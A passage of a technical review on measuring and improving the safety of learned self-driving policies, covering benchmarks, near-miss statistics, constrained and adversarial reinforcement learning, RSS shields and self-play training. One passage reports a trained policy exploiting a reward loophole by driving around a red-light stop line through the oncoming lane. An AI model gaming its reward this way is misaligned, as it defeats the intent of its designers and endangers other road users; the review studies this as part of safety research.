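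*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a learned model at 0.786 on the 2025 edition. The organisers revise the scoring every year, so the difference isn't an exact measure of progress.

A high score shows that ordinary traffic looks right for about eight seconds, but it provides almost no evidence about rare crashes. If one model's simulated drivers collide in one version out of 1,000, there is a 3 percent chance that at least one of a scene's 32 simulated versions contains a collision. If another model's drivers collide in one out of 10 million, the chance is about 1 in 300,000. In nearly every scene, both models would show no collisions and get the same collision score. The benchmark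 can also penalise safe driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made a recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road, so simulated cars that stayed on the road lost points for being unrealistic.

### From near misses to crashes

Because crashes are rare, traffic engineers often measure danger through near misses. Their surrogate measures include time to collision, the deceleration a car would need to avoid a crash, and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. They can then extrapolate from near misses to the crash rate using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample.

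Suppose we define a near miss as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and let y be the amount by which it falls short. For a wide range of random quantities, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so y = 1.5. Engineers estimate σ and ξ from the near misses and then calculate the share that would reach 1.5. The table does this for σ = 0.15.

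| Shape ξ | Near misses per crash |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1,050,000 |
| 0 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,300 |

With 400 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish well between these values, though the crash rates they imply differ by a factor of more than 300. With 40,000 near misses, it falls to 0.005, and the range for the same σ narrows to between 17,000 and 29,000 near misses per crash. A car that has a near miss every 50 miles would collect 40,000 in 2 million miles. At 22,000 near misses per crash, it would have had about two crashes, far too few to estimate the rate directly.

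The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues calculated times to collision from the sensor data of autonomous vehicles and used them to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A follow-up to that work, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), extends the model to whole corridors and includes near misses with roadside objects. These models estimate the risk on a stretch of road, not the risk of a particular driving policy.

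The method assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is plausible for human drivers, since a moment's inattention can produce either, depending on luck. But the ratio of crashes to near misses isn't fixed, even in simple traffic. When *RADE* (2025) increased both the number of vehicles and the riskiness of their behaviour in simulation, the density of encounters with a post-encroachment time below 0.4 seconds tripled, while the crash rate rose twelvefold, from 7.3 to 88.9 percent, so a prediction based on a constant ratio would have been wrong by a factor of four.

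Waymo's record suggests that ratios from human driving don't apply to driverless cars either. In its human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, about ten of Waymo's own injury crashes would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 1 percent. There were three. The human ratio overestimates the danger here, but it could underestimate it for another system.

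Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, show the opposite error. Autoware isn't a pure reinforcement-learning policy, and the researchers bypassed its perception by giving it the true positions of other road users. In 150 runs where a pedestrian used a crosswalk, the car never came closer than 4.5 metres. An extrapolation from those distances would put the probability of hitting a pedestrian close to zero. But when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, the car hit them in 26 of 33 test cases. The researchers chose many of these cases to be difficult, so 26 in 33 isn't the rate to expect in ordinary driving, but no number of crosswalk runs would have revealed the problem.

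A learned policy could fail in the same way within a single situation. Suppose it brakes for every pedestrian it recognises, with a varying margin, and fails to recognise one in 10 million. All of its near misses come from late braking, while its crashes come from not braking at all, so the tail of the braking margins contains no information about the crash rate. Training can make this worse. A penalty for coming too close, like the risk term that Abouelazm and colleagues added, removes near misses with recognised pedestrians but doesn't help the policy avoid the ones it fails to recognise. The extrapolated crash rate would then fall while the real one barely changed.

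The truck tests may show such a pattern. Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions and only ten near misses in the 300 runs from their diffusion model. They defined a near miss as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds without contact. The search favoured dangerous encounters, so we can't compare this ratio directly with the nine near crashes per crash among human drivers. The planner may seldom recover in time once its estimate of the other vehicle's position is badly wrong.

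### Combining the evidence in a safety case

In a safety case, each kind of evidence can support a different part of the formula for λ. Road recordings provide the frequencies f(s). Simulation provides the failure probabilities q(s), and track tests check some of them with a real car. The record on public roads bounds the whole sum, including u. Waymo combined these sources in 2023, citing tens of millions of miles on public roads, tens of billions in simulation, reconstructed fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests.

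Liu and colleagues propose that an independent body run two tests. The first resembles a driving exam in which the car must demonstrate 14 skills without a collision. The second uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in simulated traffic. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It often drove very cautiously, for instance overreacting to about 80 percent of cut-ins, but still crashed about three times per thousand simulated miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

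The examination tests a few dozen cases per skill, on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The stated confidence in each skill depends on that assumption, but the simulated traffic produced a counterexample. At a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck while planning a new path, but only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. A neural network can have similarly narrow faults, which may be harder to find and fix.

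Track tests check a simulator only on the parts of the test that are real. When Liu and colleagues drove Autoware on a physical track, the car and its brakes were real, but the surrounding traffic was virtual and they again bypassed perception. The test therefore checked the vehicle's dynamics but not the traffic model, which could have been wrong in the same way as before. They also tested a Tesla with its own sensors against a dummy car and a dummy child, and it passed all ten cases. Even if the ten had been a random sample, this would only show that it fails in fewer than 26 percent of such cases.

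The simulated estimate depends most on the assumption that u is small. Engineers can correct frequencies from recordings and measure braking on a track. They can't build a test for a situation nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how often such situations occur. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles and met 20 kinds of situation exactly once, the standard Good–Turing estimate puts the rate of entirely new kinds at about 20 per 10 million miles, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Engineers have to guess what share of these end in a catastrophe. If the share is one in 100, u is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, as large as the entire simulated estimate in the cut-in example, and if it is one in ten, u is ten times that estimate.

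Only driving on real roads can put an upper limit on u without such a guess. One hundred million miles without a serious crash would put λ below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per mile with 95 percent confidence, whatever the simulator left out. But that limit applies only to the software the fleet ran and the cities and weather it drove in. Waymo's cars had driven far more than 100 million miles before floods forced the company to suspend service in six cities.

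## How can a policy be trained or constrained to avoid catastrophic states?

In the earlier example, policy A earned 1.00 points per trip and crashed once in 100,000 trips, while the more cautious policy B earned 0.97 and crashed once in 10 million. The designer had to guess a crash penalty large enough to make B the better choice. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on the crash probability, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training until the policy meets that limit. Engineers can also train a policy on its worst outcomes or on unusually dangerous traffic, or add rules outside the policy that block dangerous actions.

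### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected safety cost and d the limit on that cost. The designer wants the highest J among policies with C(π) ≤ d. The usual method combines the two in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is never negative. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to increase L, treating λ as a fixed penalty, and then it updates the multiplier:

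λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. While the policy's cost is above the limit, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls and the policy can give up some safety for reward.

If the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, λ is the crash penalty. Suppose the limit is one crash in a million trips, the step size is a million, and the algorithm can choose only between A and B. It starts with λ = 0 and policy A, which crashes ten times as often as the limit allows, so λ rises by an average of 9 per update. After about 340 updates, λ passes 3,030, the penalty above which B is better than A, and the algorithm switches to B. B crashes a tenth as often as the limit allows, so λ falls by an average of 0.9 per update until A is better again.

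In the long run, the algorithm uses A for one update in eleven. The crash probability averaged over all updates is then exactly one in a million, but A's is still ten times the limit, and an engineer who stops training on one of A's updates will deploy A. The choice is rarely this stark in practice, because a policy can change gradually. Even so, *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the multiplier updates as prone to significant oscillations.

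The algorithm also has to estimate C from a limited number of trips. As before, 99 percent of A's batches of 1,000 trips contain no crash. λ falls by 1 after each of these, as it would for a perfectly safe policy, and rises by 999 after a batch with one crash. These changes are correct on average, but a single batch gives almost no information about whether the policy meets the limit. Many algorithms therefore train a second network to predict the cost from each state. If its predictions are wrong by 10⁻⁴, the algorithm can't use them to enforce a limit of 10⁻⁶.

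Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argued that limiting the expected cost of a whole trip doesn't keep the car safe at each moment. Their method keeps that limit as a long-term constraint and assigns a cost of 1 whenever the car hits something or leaves its lane. It adds a short-term constraint that every sequence of five states should satisfy rules on speed, time to collision and heading, and trains a network to recognise sequences that break these rules. Each constraint has its own multiplier.

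The policies were trained on 20 random road maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested on 20 new ones. The table compares the proposed method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with ordinary Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, a closely related algorithm.

| Method | Trips completed | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
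| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The ordinary Lagrangian reduced PPO's cost by 83 percent, but the car completed fewer trips. The TRPO version's cost was only 0.26 higher than the new method's, well within the variation between repeated tests, but the car reached its destination only about a quarter of the time. The new method's clear advantage is that it completes far more trips.

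Even the best policy had an average cost of more than 1 per trip, though this doesn't necessarily mean one crash per trip, because one long contact may count several times. In a separate test at a junction, the car reached its destination in all 50 runs but still had collisions, with an average cost of 0.64. Hu, Chen and colleagues attribute the collisions at junctions and roundabouts partly to the car's caution, because other simulated vehicles hit it while it waited to give way. A rival method had a lower cost at the junction, but its car often left the lane to avoid other vehicles and completed only 86 percent of the runs.

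DSAC-H, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has no multiplier to adjust. At each update, it calculates g_r, the change in the policy's parameters that most increases reward, and g_c, the change that most reduces the safety cost. The simplest update would be their sum, ĝ = g_r + g_c, but when the two conflict, this can make one of the objectives worse. DSAC-H instead uses the step h that

maximises min(g_r · h, g_c · h), subject to ‖h − ĝ‖ ≤ 0.9‖ĝ‖.

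Each product measures how much the step improves one objective, so the method favours whichever objective improves less. Suppose the policy has only two parameters, with g_r = (3, 0) and g_c = (−2, 1). Using their sum, (1, 1), as the step improves reward by 3 but worsens safety by 1. DSAC-H's step is about (0.43, 2.14), which improves both by 1.28.

This makes training steadier but doesn't enforce a limit. The weight on safety stays at 1.0 no matter how often the car crashes. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, no step can improve both objectives, and the crash probability at that point may be well above what the designer would accept.

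Zhang and colleagues tested DSAC-H on simulated multi-lane roads in 50 scenarios not used in training. The car drove 600 km without a collision. By the rule of three, its crash rate is below one per 200 km with 95 percent confidence. That upper bound is about 8,000 crashes per million miles, roughly 2,000 times human drivers' police-reported crash rate. Zhang and colleagues left aggressive drivers and near-collision situations to future work.

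### Training on the worst outcomes

DSAC-H estimates a distribution of returns, the total scores that could follow each action, but it uses only the mean to update the policy. A designer who wants to avoid rare disasters can use the worst part of the distribution instead.

A network can represent the distribution of returns by its quantiles. To learn the 5 percent quantile, for example, the network is penalized 19 times as much per point for estimating too high as for estimating too low. The estimate then settles where 5 percent of the outcomes fall below it. Lecerf trained such a network on the left turn across traffic. A full distribution is useful there because the returns can have two peaks, one for oncoming drivers who slow down and one for those who don't, and the mean falls between them at a score that hardly ever occurs.

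The earlier reward for this turn gives 10 points for clearing the junction, −0.1 for each second of waiting and −100 for a collision. Suppose the car can go now, with probability q of a collision, or wait 20 seconds for a gap that is certain to be safe. Waiting scores 8. Going now scores 10 − 110q on average, so a policy that maximises average reward goes whenever q is below 1 in 55. If the policy instead maximises the mean of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, going scores 10 − 2,200q, and the car goes only when q is below 1 in 1,100.

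This makes the policy 20 times more cautious, but 1 in 1,100 is still a very high crash probability. With one such turn every five miles, a car that always turned at this threshold would crash once every 5,500 miles. Using the worst 1 percent of outcomes would make the threshold another five times stricter. In this example, multiplying the crash penalty would have the same effect, as discussed earlier for conditional value at risk.

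Very rare crashes can also disappear from the learned distribution. Suppose the network estimates 200 equally spaced quantiles, each representing half a percent of outcomes. The lowest is then at about the 0.25 percent level. A policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 would have almost the same 200 values at the start of a trip as a policy that never crashes, because its crashes all lie below the lowest quantile. The average of the 200 values would also leave the crashes out, although an ordinary mean would include them.

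The distribution becomes useful when the car is close to danger. If an oncoming driver has a one in ten chance of hitting the car, about 20 of the 200 quantiles are crash scores, and the policy can respond. But the network needs crashes in its training data to learn these scores, and a safe policy produces very few.

Lecerf distinguishes uncertainty due to randomness in the environment, such as the roll of a die, from uncertainty due to the driver's lack of knowledge. A car can reduce the second kind by creeping into a junction to see whether others will give way. A distribution of returns mainly describes variation in the training episodes, so it may not reflect a danger that none of them contained.

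### Training on hard cases

Engineers can train a policy on rare situations by adding an adversary, a second network that learns to make the policy fail. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) uses an adversary that changes what the policy observes and how its surroundings develop. Training alternates between the two networks. The adversary learns which changes, within set bounds, most alter the policy's choices and reduce its reward, and then the policy learns to drive well despite them.

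Researchers compared their policy with several others on a simulated highway. In normal traffic, a policy trained with ordinary PPO had almost seven times as many collisions when its observations were attacked as when they weren't. A policy trained by an earlier adversarial method had only 6 percent more. This is good evidence that adversarial training protects against the kind of attack used in training. It doesn't show how often a car would crash in ordinary fog or traffic, which aren't designed to defeat the policy.

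An adversary can also change the traffic. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a sudden cut-in may be easy for a mature policy and hard for an immature one. They therefore train a network to find scenes that are difficult for the current policy. The network selects the eight road users that matter most in a scene, changes their speeds or when they appear, and can also change the car's starting state. The same policy then drives the original and altered scenes, and each drive gets a threat score that measures how dangerous its worst moments were. The network learns to maximize the difference between the two scores, within a cap on each change.

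The policy trained on about 4 million km of simulated driving. On NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark, it avoided at-fault collisions in 99.8 percent of the original scenes and 96.7 percent of a harder set of synthetic scenes. The best earlier method in the comparison avoided them in 94.5 percent of the harder set. The new policy still has an at-fault collision in about one of every 30 harder scenes, which is frequent, but we can't convert this to a rate per mile without knowing how often such scenes occur.

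It isn't clear how much of this result comes from the altered scenes. The paper compares against three simpler training methods, but their scores are identical to those another table in the paper gives for three other groups' systems. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the comparison isn't reliable evidence. The separate learning curves show the policy reaching a given collision score after half as much driving as ordinary PPO.

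Training on hard cases can make a policy too cautious. If one oncoming driver in ten deliberately speeds up to hit the car in training, and the policy can't tell which ones will, it will learn to wait for an empty road, which may never come on a busy street. If the dangerous drivers behave differently early on, for example by not slowing down, the policy can learn to wait only for them. Importance weights can correct for the inflated frequency of dangerous drivers, but they also bring back much of the noise that made rare crashes hard to learn from.

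A policy can also adapt too closely to unrealistic opponents. If the simulated attacker always swerves left at the last moment, the policy may learn to dodge right, which is useless against a driver who hasn't noticed the car. Scenes in which every action ends in a crash don't help either. *ScenePilot* (2026) addresses this by generating scenes in which a collision is physically avoidable but the current policy doesn't avoid it.

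Engineers can also let the policy retry situations in which it has failed. They save the simulator's state as it runs and, after a crash, restart from a few seconds earlier. If a policy crashes once in 10 million 25-second trips, finding one crash takes about eight years of simulated driving. Repeating the last five seconds before the crash a thousand times takes less than an hour and a half.

Engineers who restart a training episode shortly before a collision must leave the policy enough time to avoid it. A car travelling at 60 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 51 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking. If the episode restarts one second away from an obstacle that blocks the road, every attempt ends in a crash. Engineers also need to vary the scene, or the policy may learn to avoid a crash only in that scene.

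### Learned desires and a fixed planner

None of these training methods guarantees that the policy will choose a safe action in a new situation. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed putting the guarantee outside the learned policy. In their design, the learned policy chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a lateral position on the road, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep a distance from each nearby vehicle. A planner with no learned components then turns these desires into a path.

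The planner gives each possible path a score. If the policy's chosen desire is to give way to another vehicle, for instance, the score gets worse unless the car reaches the point where their paths cross at least half a second after that vehicle. Hard constraints rule out any path, whatever its score, that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The policy can choose a desire that would lead to a crash, but the planner must reject any path that breaks a constraint.

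This division also makes learning easier. The crash penalty no longer has to be enormous, because the reward mainly has to teach comfort and good negotiation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also split the desires into a sequence of smaller choices, such as whether to change lane and then whether to accelerate. Once the policy has chosen a lane change, it can learn how to treat nearby vehicles from episodes of 20 to 30 steps (two or three seconds) instead of the 250 steps of a whole merge, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

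The guarantee depends on sufficient constraints and accurate predictions. In the demonstration, each planned path lasted one second. A car at 16 metres per second (36 mph) travels 16 metres in that time but needs 18 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If a stationary lorry is 17 metres ahead, a one-second path can satisfy the distance constraint almost to its end even though the collision is already inevitable. The constraints must therefore also ensure that the car can still stop when the path ends.

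### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye (2017) proposed rules for avoiding catastrophic states, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists five RSS rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any collision it can avoid without causing another.

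For the first rule, RSS calculates the smallest safe gap behind another car by imagining the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. For a short response time, the rear car keeps accelerating, and then it brakes at some minimum rate. The required gap is

d = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_rear) − v_f²/(2b_front)]₊,

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_rear is its minimum braking rate and b_front is the front car's maximum. The brackets with a plus sign mean that the gap is zero if the result is negative.

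Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, and the front car can brake at 8. The rear car reaches 21.5 metres per second before it starts to brake. The table gives the required gap for two assumptions about how hard it then brakes.

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
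|---|---|---|
| Travelled by the rear car during the response | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Travelled by the rear car while braking | 57.8 | 38.5 |
| Travelled by the front car while braking | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Required gap | 43.2 | 23.9 |

The choice of assumed braking rate changes the required gap by 19 metres, so an engineer can use it to make the car look safer or more efficient. A car that keeps a 24-metre gap must actually be able to brake at 6 m/s². If worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², in the worst case it will hit the front car at about 28 mph.

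If the assumptions hold, the guarantee is much stronger than anything training provides. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof covers every combination of speeds and distances that the model allows, however rare. The engineer needs to estimate only how hard drivers can brake, not how often they brake suddenly. The proof uses the worst-case criterion from earlier in this report, with the set of disturbances written as formulas.

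The drawback of RSS distances is that they require larger gaps. *ScenePilot* describes them as intentionally conservative. In dense traffic, other drivers will move into a gap of 43 metres. Each time, the car has to slow down to restore the distance, and another driver may then move into the new gap.

RSS can also work as a shield, a component outside the learned policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. He and colleagues gave their adversarially trained policy a mask based on a version of the distance formula that also limits how suddenly the car brakes. The policy chooses among five actions, and the mask gives zero probability to any it classifies as unsafe. If the car in front is too close, for example, the policy can't accelerate.

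Their car had no collisions in the simulated highway tests. It also merged successfully in every test run on a slip road, with and without attacks on its observations, although it had not met this situation in training. By the rule of three, 100 such runs without a collision show only that the collision probability is below 3 percent per run. They also ran the policy on a small robot vehicle in an empty 8-metre by 8-metre laboratory space, which tested whether attacks could make it turn but not whether it could avoid a collision. They leave theoretical guarantees to future research.

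The mask is weaker than RSS. When the car in front is too close, the mask blocks acceleration but lets the policy keep its speed, whereas RSS would require the car to brake. The mask also blocks braking when the car behind is too close. If cars are too close both in front and behind, and the neighbouring lanes are occupied, the policy can only keep its lane and speed, even when braking is the only way to avoid hitting the car in front.

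### What a shield adds and what it misses

*Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues at Ford, 2022) tested a shield for highway driving. Once a second, a reinforcement-learning policy chose one of 12 combinations of speed change and lane change. The shield then compared the distance to nearby vehicles with the relative speed. If the gap was too small, it replaced the action with braking, hard braking or holding speed, depending on the time to collision. It could also cancel a lane change halfway through.

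Without the filter, training always ended in collisions and never produced a decent policy. With it, the policy learned to drive well in about 2,000 episodes. This is probably partly because the algorithm recorded every blocked action with the same penalty as a real collision, so the policy could learn from thousands of crashes that the filter had prevented. The penalty also discourages a policy from relying on the filter to correct it.

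When Nageshrao and colleagues let the policy keep learning from the actions the filter blocked over another 30,000 episodes, the number of interventions fell but never reached zero. They suggest that the neural network still made occasional errors and that the filter's fixed rules were too rigid. Some interventions may therefore have blocked safe actions.

The rules can also be too lenient. Time to collision depends on relative speed, so two cars travelling at the same speed have an infinite time to collision even if they are very close together. The filter then requires only a fixed minimum gap, whereas RSS would require 24 or 43 metres in the example above, because the front car might brake. For a wider range of situations, the Ford team developed a filter based on control barrier functions. Such a function h is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set, and the filter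 allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a constant. If h is the spare distance to the car in front and κ is 0.5 per second, the car may close in at up to 10 metres per second with 20 metres to spare, but at only 1 metre per second with 2 metres to spare.

A shield can't react to something the sensors have missed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* points out that RSS can't guarantee a car will avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that it hasn't detected. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous action on one trip in 10,000 and the shield fails to stop one such action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they cause a crash on one trip in 10 million. Now suppose the policy and the shield use the same sensor data, and the sensors miss a pedestrian on one trip in a million. The total crash probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per trip, and 91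 percent of it comes from missed pedestrians, so even a perfect shield would remove only the other 9 percent.

The shield also depends on assumptions about other road users. If everyone followed the RSS rules, there should be no accidents, but *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that we don't control the other vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports criticism that RSS's assumptions about other vehicles may be too simple for mixed traffic. In training, the Ford team similarly assumed that no simulated driver would run into the car ahead.

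Even a careful driver can break the assumption about braking. Suppose the front car in the example hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, without travelling the 25 metres the calculation allowed for its braking. A car following at the 24-metre gap would then hit it at up to 39 mph, even if the following car responded on time and braked at 6 metres per second squared. The gap would have to be 49 metres to cover this case.

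Nageshrao and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may cover only the situations their designers considered. A filter that checks distances to other vehicles would not stop a car from driving into floodwater on an empty road. Engineers can add a rule for water only if they think of it, and the car must also be able to recognise the water.

In an irrecoverable state, a shield that only blocks unsafe actions would block every action, so it needs a fallback. Braking as hard as possible is usually reasonable because it reduces the impact speed, but it may cause a second collision if a lorry is close behind. If the car can choose between hitting a barrier at 30 mph and another vehicle at 20 mph, the distance formula doesn't distinguish between them because both count as failures, so the designer has to rank the outcomes by severity.

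## How safe are learned driving policies now, and what does caution cost?

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report a policy that averages more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in simulation. They count any collision or departure from the road as an incident. They trained the policy at Apple purely by self-play, without recordings of human drivers, in a simulator called Gigaflow. For comparison, they cite an American average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

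### Gigaflow

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by one small neural network. In under ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors, the network drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. The researchers put the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the run.

An agent earns 1 point for each waypoint it reaches. It loses α + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second and α is a number between 0 and 3 that the simulator draws at random for that agent. It also loses up to 3 points for leaving the road and up to 1 for crossing a stop line on red, and smaller terms cover comfort, lane position and direction of travel. Each agent observes its own values but not those of the others, so it has to handle neighbours that may be careful or may make little effort to avoid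 crashing.

Even with α at 3 and the car at 20 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is only 5 points. At one incident per 3 million km, the probability of an incident in a ten-minute drive is about 10⁻⁶, so by the rule of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues the penalty should have been far above a million. Five points were probably enough because driving safely barely reduces the policy's reward in this simulator. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, and braking half a second earlier reduces its reward by a tiny fraction of a point.

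The scale of training also solved the shortage of crashes. Even at its final incident rate, the policy would have had about 530 incidents in 1.6 billion km, and it must have had far more because it began by crashing constantly. The researchers also had up to 5 percent of the agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and had up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. The algorithm discarded about 80 percent of the training steps and kept those where the action turned out noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. This filtering more than doubled the training speed. In shorter comparison runs, a version without it failed to reach up to 5 percent of its goals in time. The filtering resembles the gradient estimate that Liu and Feng analysed, which ignores ordinary driving.

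The test that produced the 3 million km figure was easier than training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored ordinary traffic lights and let the policy act 15 times a second instead of about three. All 50 vehicles in each world had the cautious settings, including α = 3. None was smaller than 2 metres by 1.5 metres, so the test had no pedestrians or cyclists. Human drivers share the road with drunk drivers and people on foot, so the comparison with the human figure of 829,000 km favours the policy, even though the human figure leaves out minor contacts. The researchers say such policies have to be transferred to real cars before anyone can make claims about the physical world.

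### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, to build a system similar to Gigaflow and eventually use it to drive a real car in the city. The team trained two policies on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The first policy drove for 630 simulated years and the second, which had a more modern design, for 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's. In Waymax, a simulator that uses short scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, the first policy collided in 4.32 percent of scenes, the second in 2.20 percent and Gigaflow's in 0.43 percent.

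In the CARLA simulator, this better policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's but scored only 17 to 29 points out of 100, while Gigaflow's scored 92 to 99. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. Of the 110 red-light violations the researchers watched, about 84 percent came from a mismatch between CARLA's definition of a violation and the one used in training. The other 16 percent came from a loophole in the reward, which penalised crossing a stop line on red. The line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy drove around it through the oncoming lane.

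The policy also had no reward for stopping at stop signs. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent of them, there was no other vehicle to consider, and in 14 percent, the policy drove on and created a dangerous situation. When a simulated pedestrian walked across a crosswalk at a fixed pace, the policy drove in front of them in 15 percent of tests.

Sisask and colleagues changed the map, the networks and parts of the reward, and they used much less computing power, so their results don't refute Gigaflow's. The results do suggest that the training method is sensitive to such choices, and that a policy that rarely collides can still drive in ways that would be illegal or alarming.

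### Learning to drive among strangers

A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn conventions that human drivers don't share. Sisask and colleagues sent two cars towards a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided in 63 tests, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one test. Two copies can do this safely because each predicts the other well, but a human on the main road expects the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

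In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues corrected much of it with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They first trained a small network to imitate the recordings. Then they trained a policy by self-play with an extra penalty,

λ × E[D(τ ‖ π)],

where D measures how far the policy's action probabilities π are from those of the imitator τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward itself was only 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

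The human data reduced at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1 to 0.7 percent of scenes. An imitation policy trained on 52 days of recordings had a rate of 1.6 percent. Collisions also became milder. Without human data, 23 percent of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2 percent for the most closely analysed policy with human data. Such impacts therefore fell from dozens in 10,000 scenes to about one. But the car left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, up from 0.6 percent, so the share of scenes it completed without a collision or road departure barely changed.

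It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained as the only learner in a mix of recorded and rule-based traffic with one that also trained among up to ten copies of itself. Their average scores were comparable, although the self-play versions received twice as many updates. In contrast, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that, for policies that drive from camera images, self-play scored 3.1 points higher than training with a single learner and 14.6 points higher than imitation.

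The results of Cornelisse and colleagues may explain the disagreement. Policies they trained against replayed humans had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with those humans, fewer than any of their self-play policies. The same policies collided in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of scenes when driving among copies of themselves. Each method worked best in the kind of traffic it had trained with, so the choice of test traffic can decide which one looks safer.

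*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to situations that Gigaflow lacks, such as construction zones, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. It uses real maps but no human driving data, and reports the best scores of any fully learned policy on two planning benchmarks, one of which focuses on unusual interactions. These scores combine safety with progress and comfort, so they don't show how often the policy crashes.

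### Why a percentage of scenes is not a crash rate

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained policies on recorded street scenes in the GPUDrive simulator. On 10,000 new scenes, the simulated vehicles reached 99.81 percent of their goals, and 0.44 percent of the vehicles collided. The table lists these figures with the other results.

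| Policy | Other traffic | Length of test | Collisions | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Cautious copies | 10 minutes | Under 1 per 3 million km | Any contact or leaving the road |
| Same policy | Rule-based cars | 8 seconds | 0.42% of scenes | Any contact |
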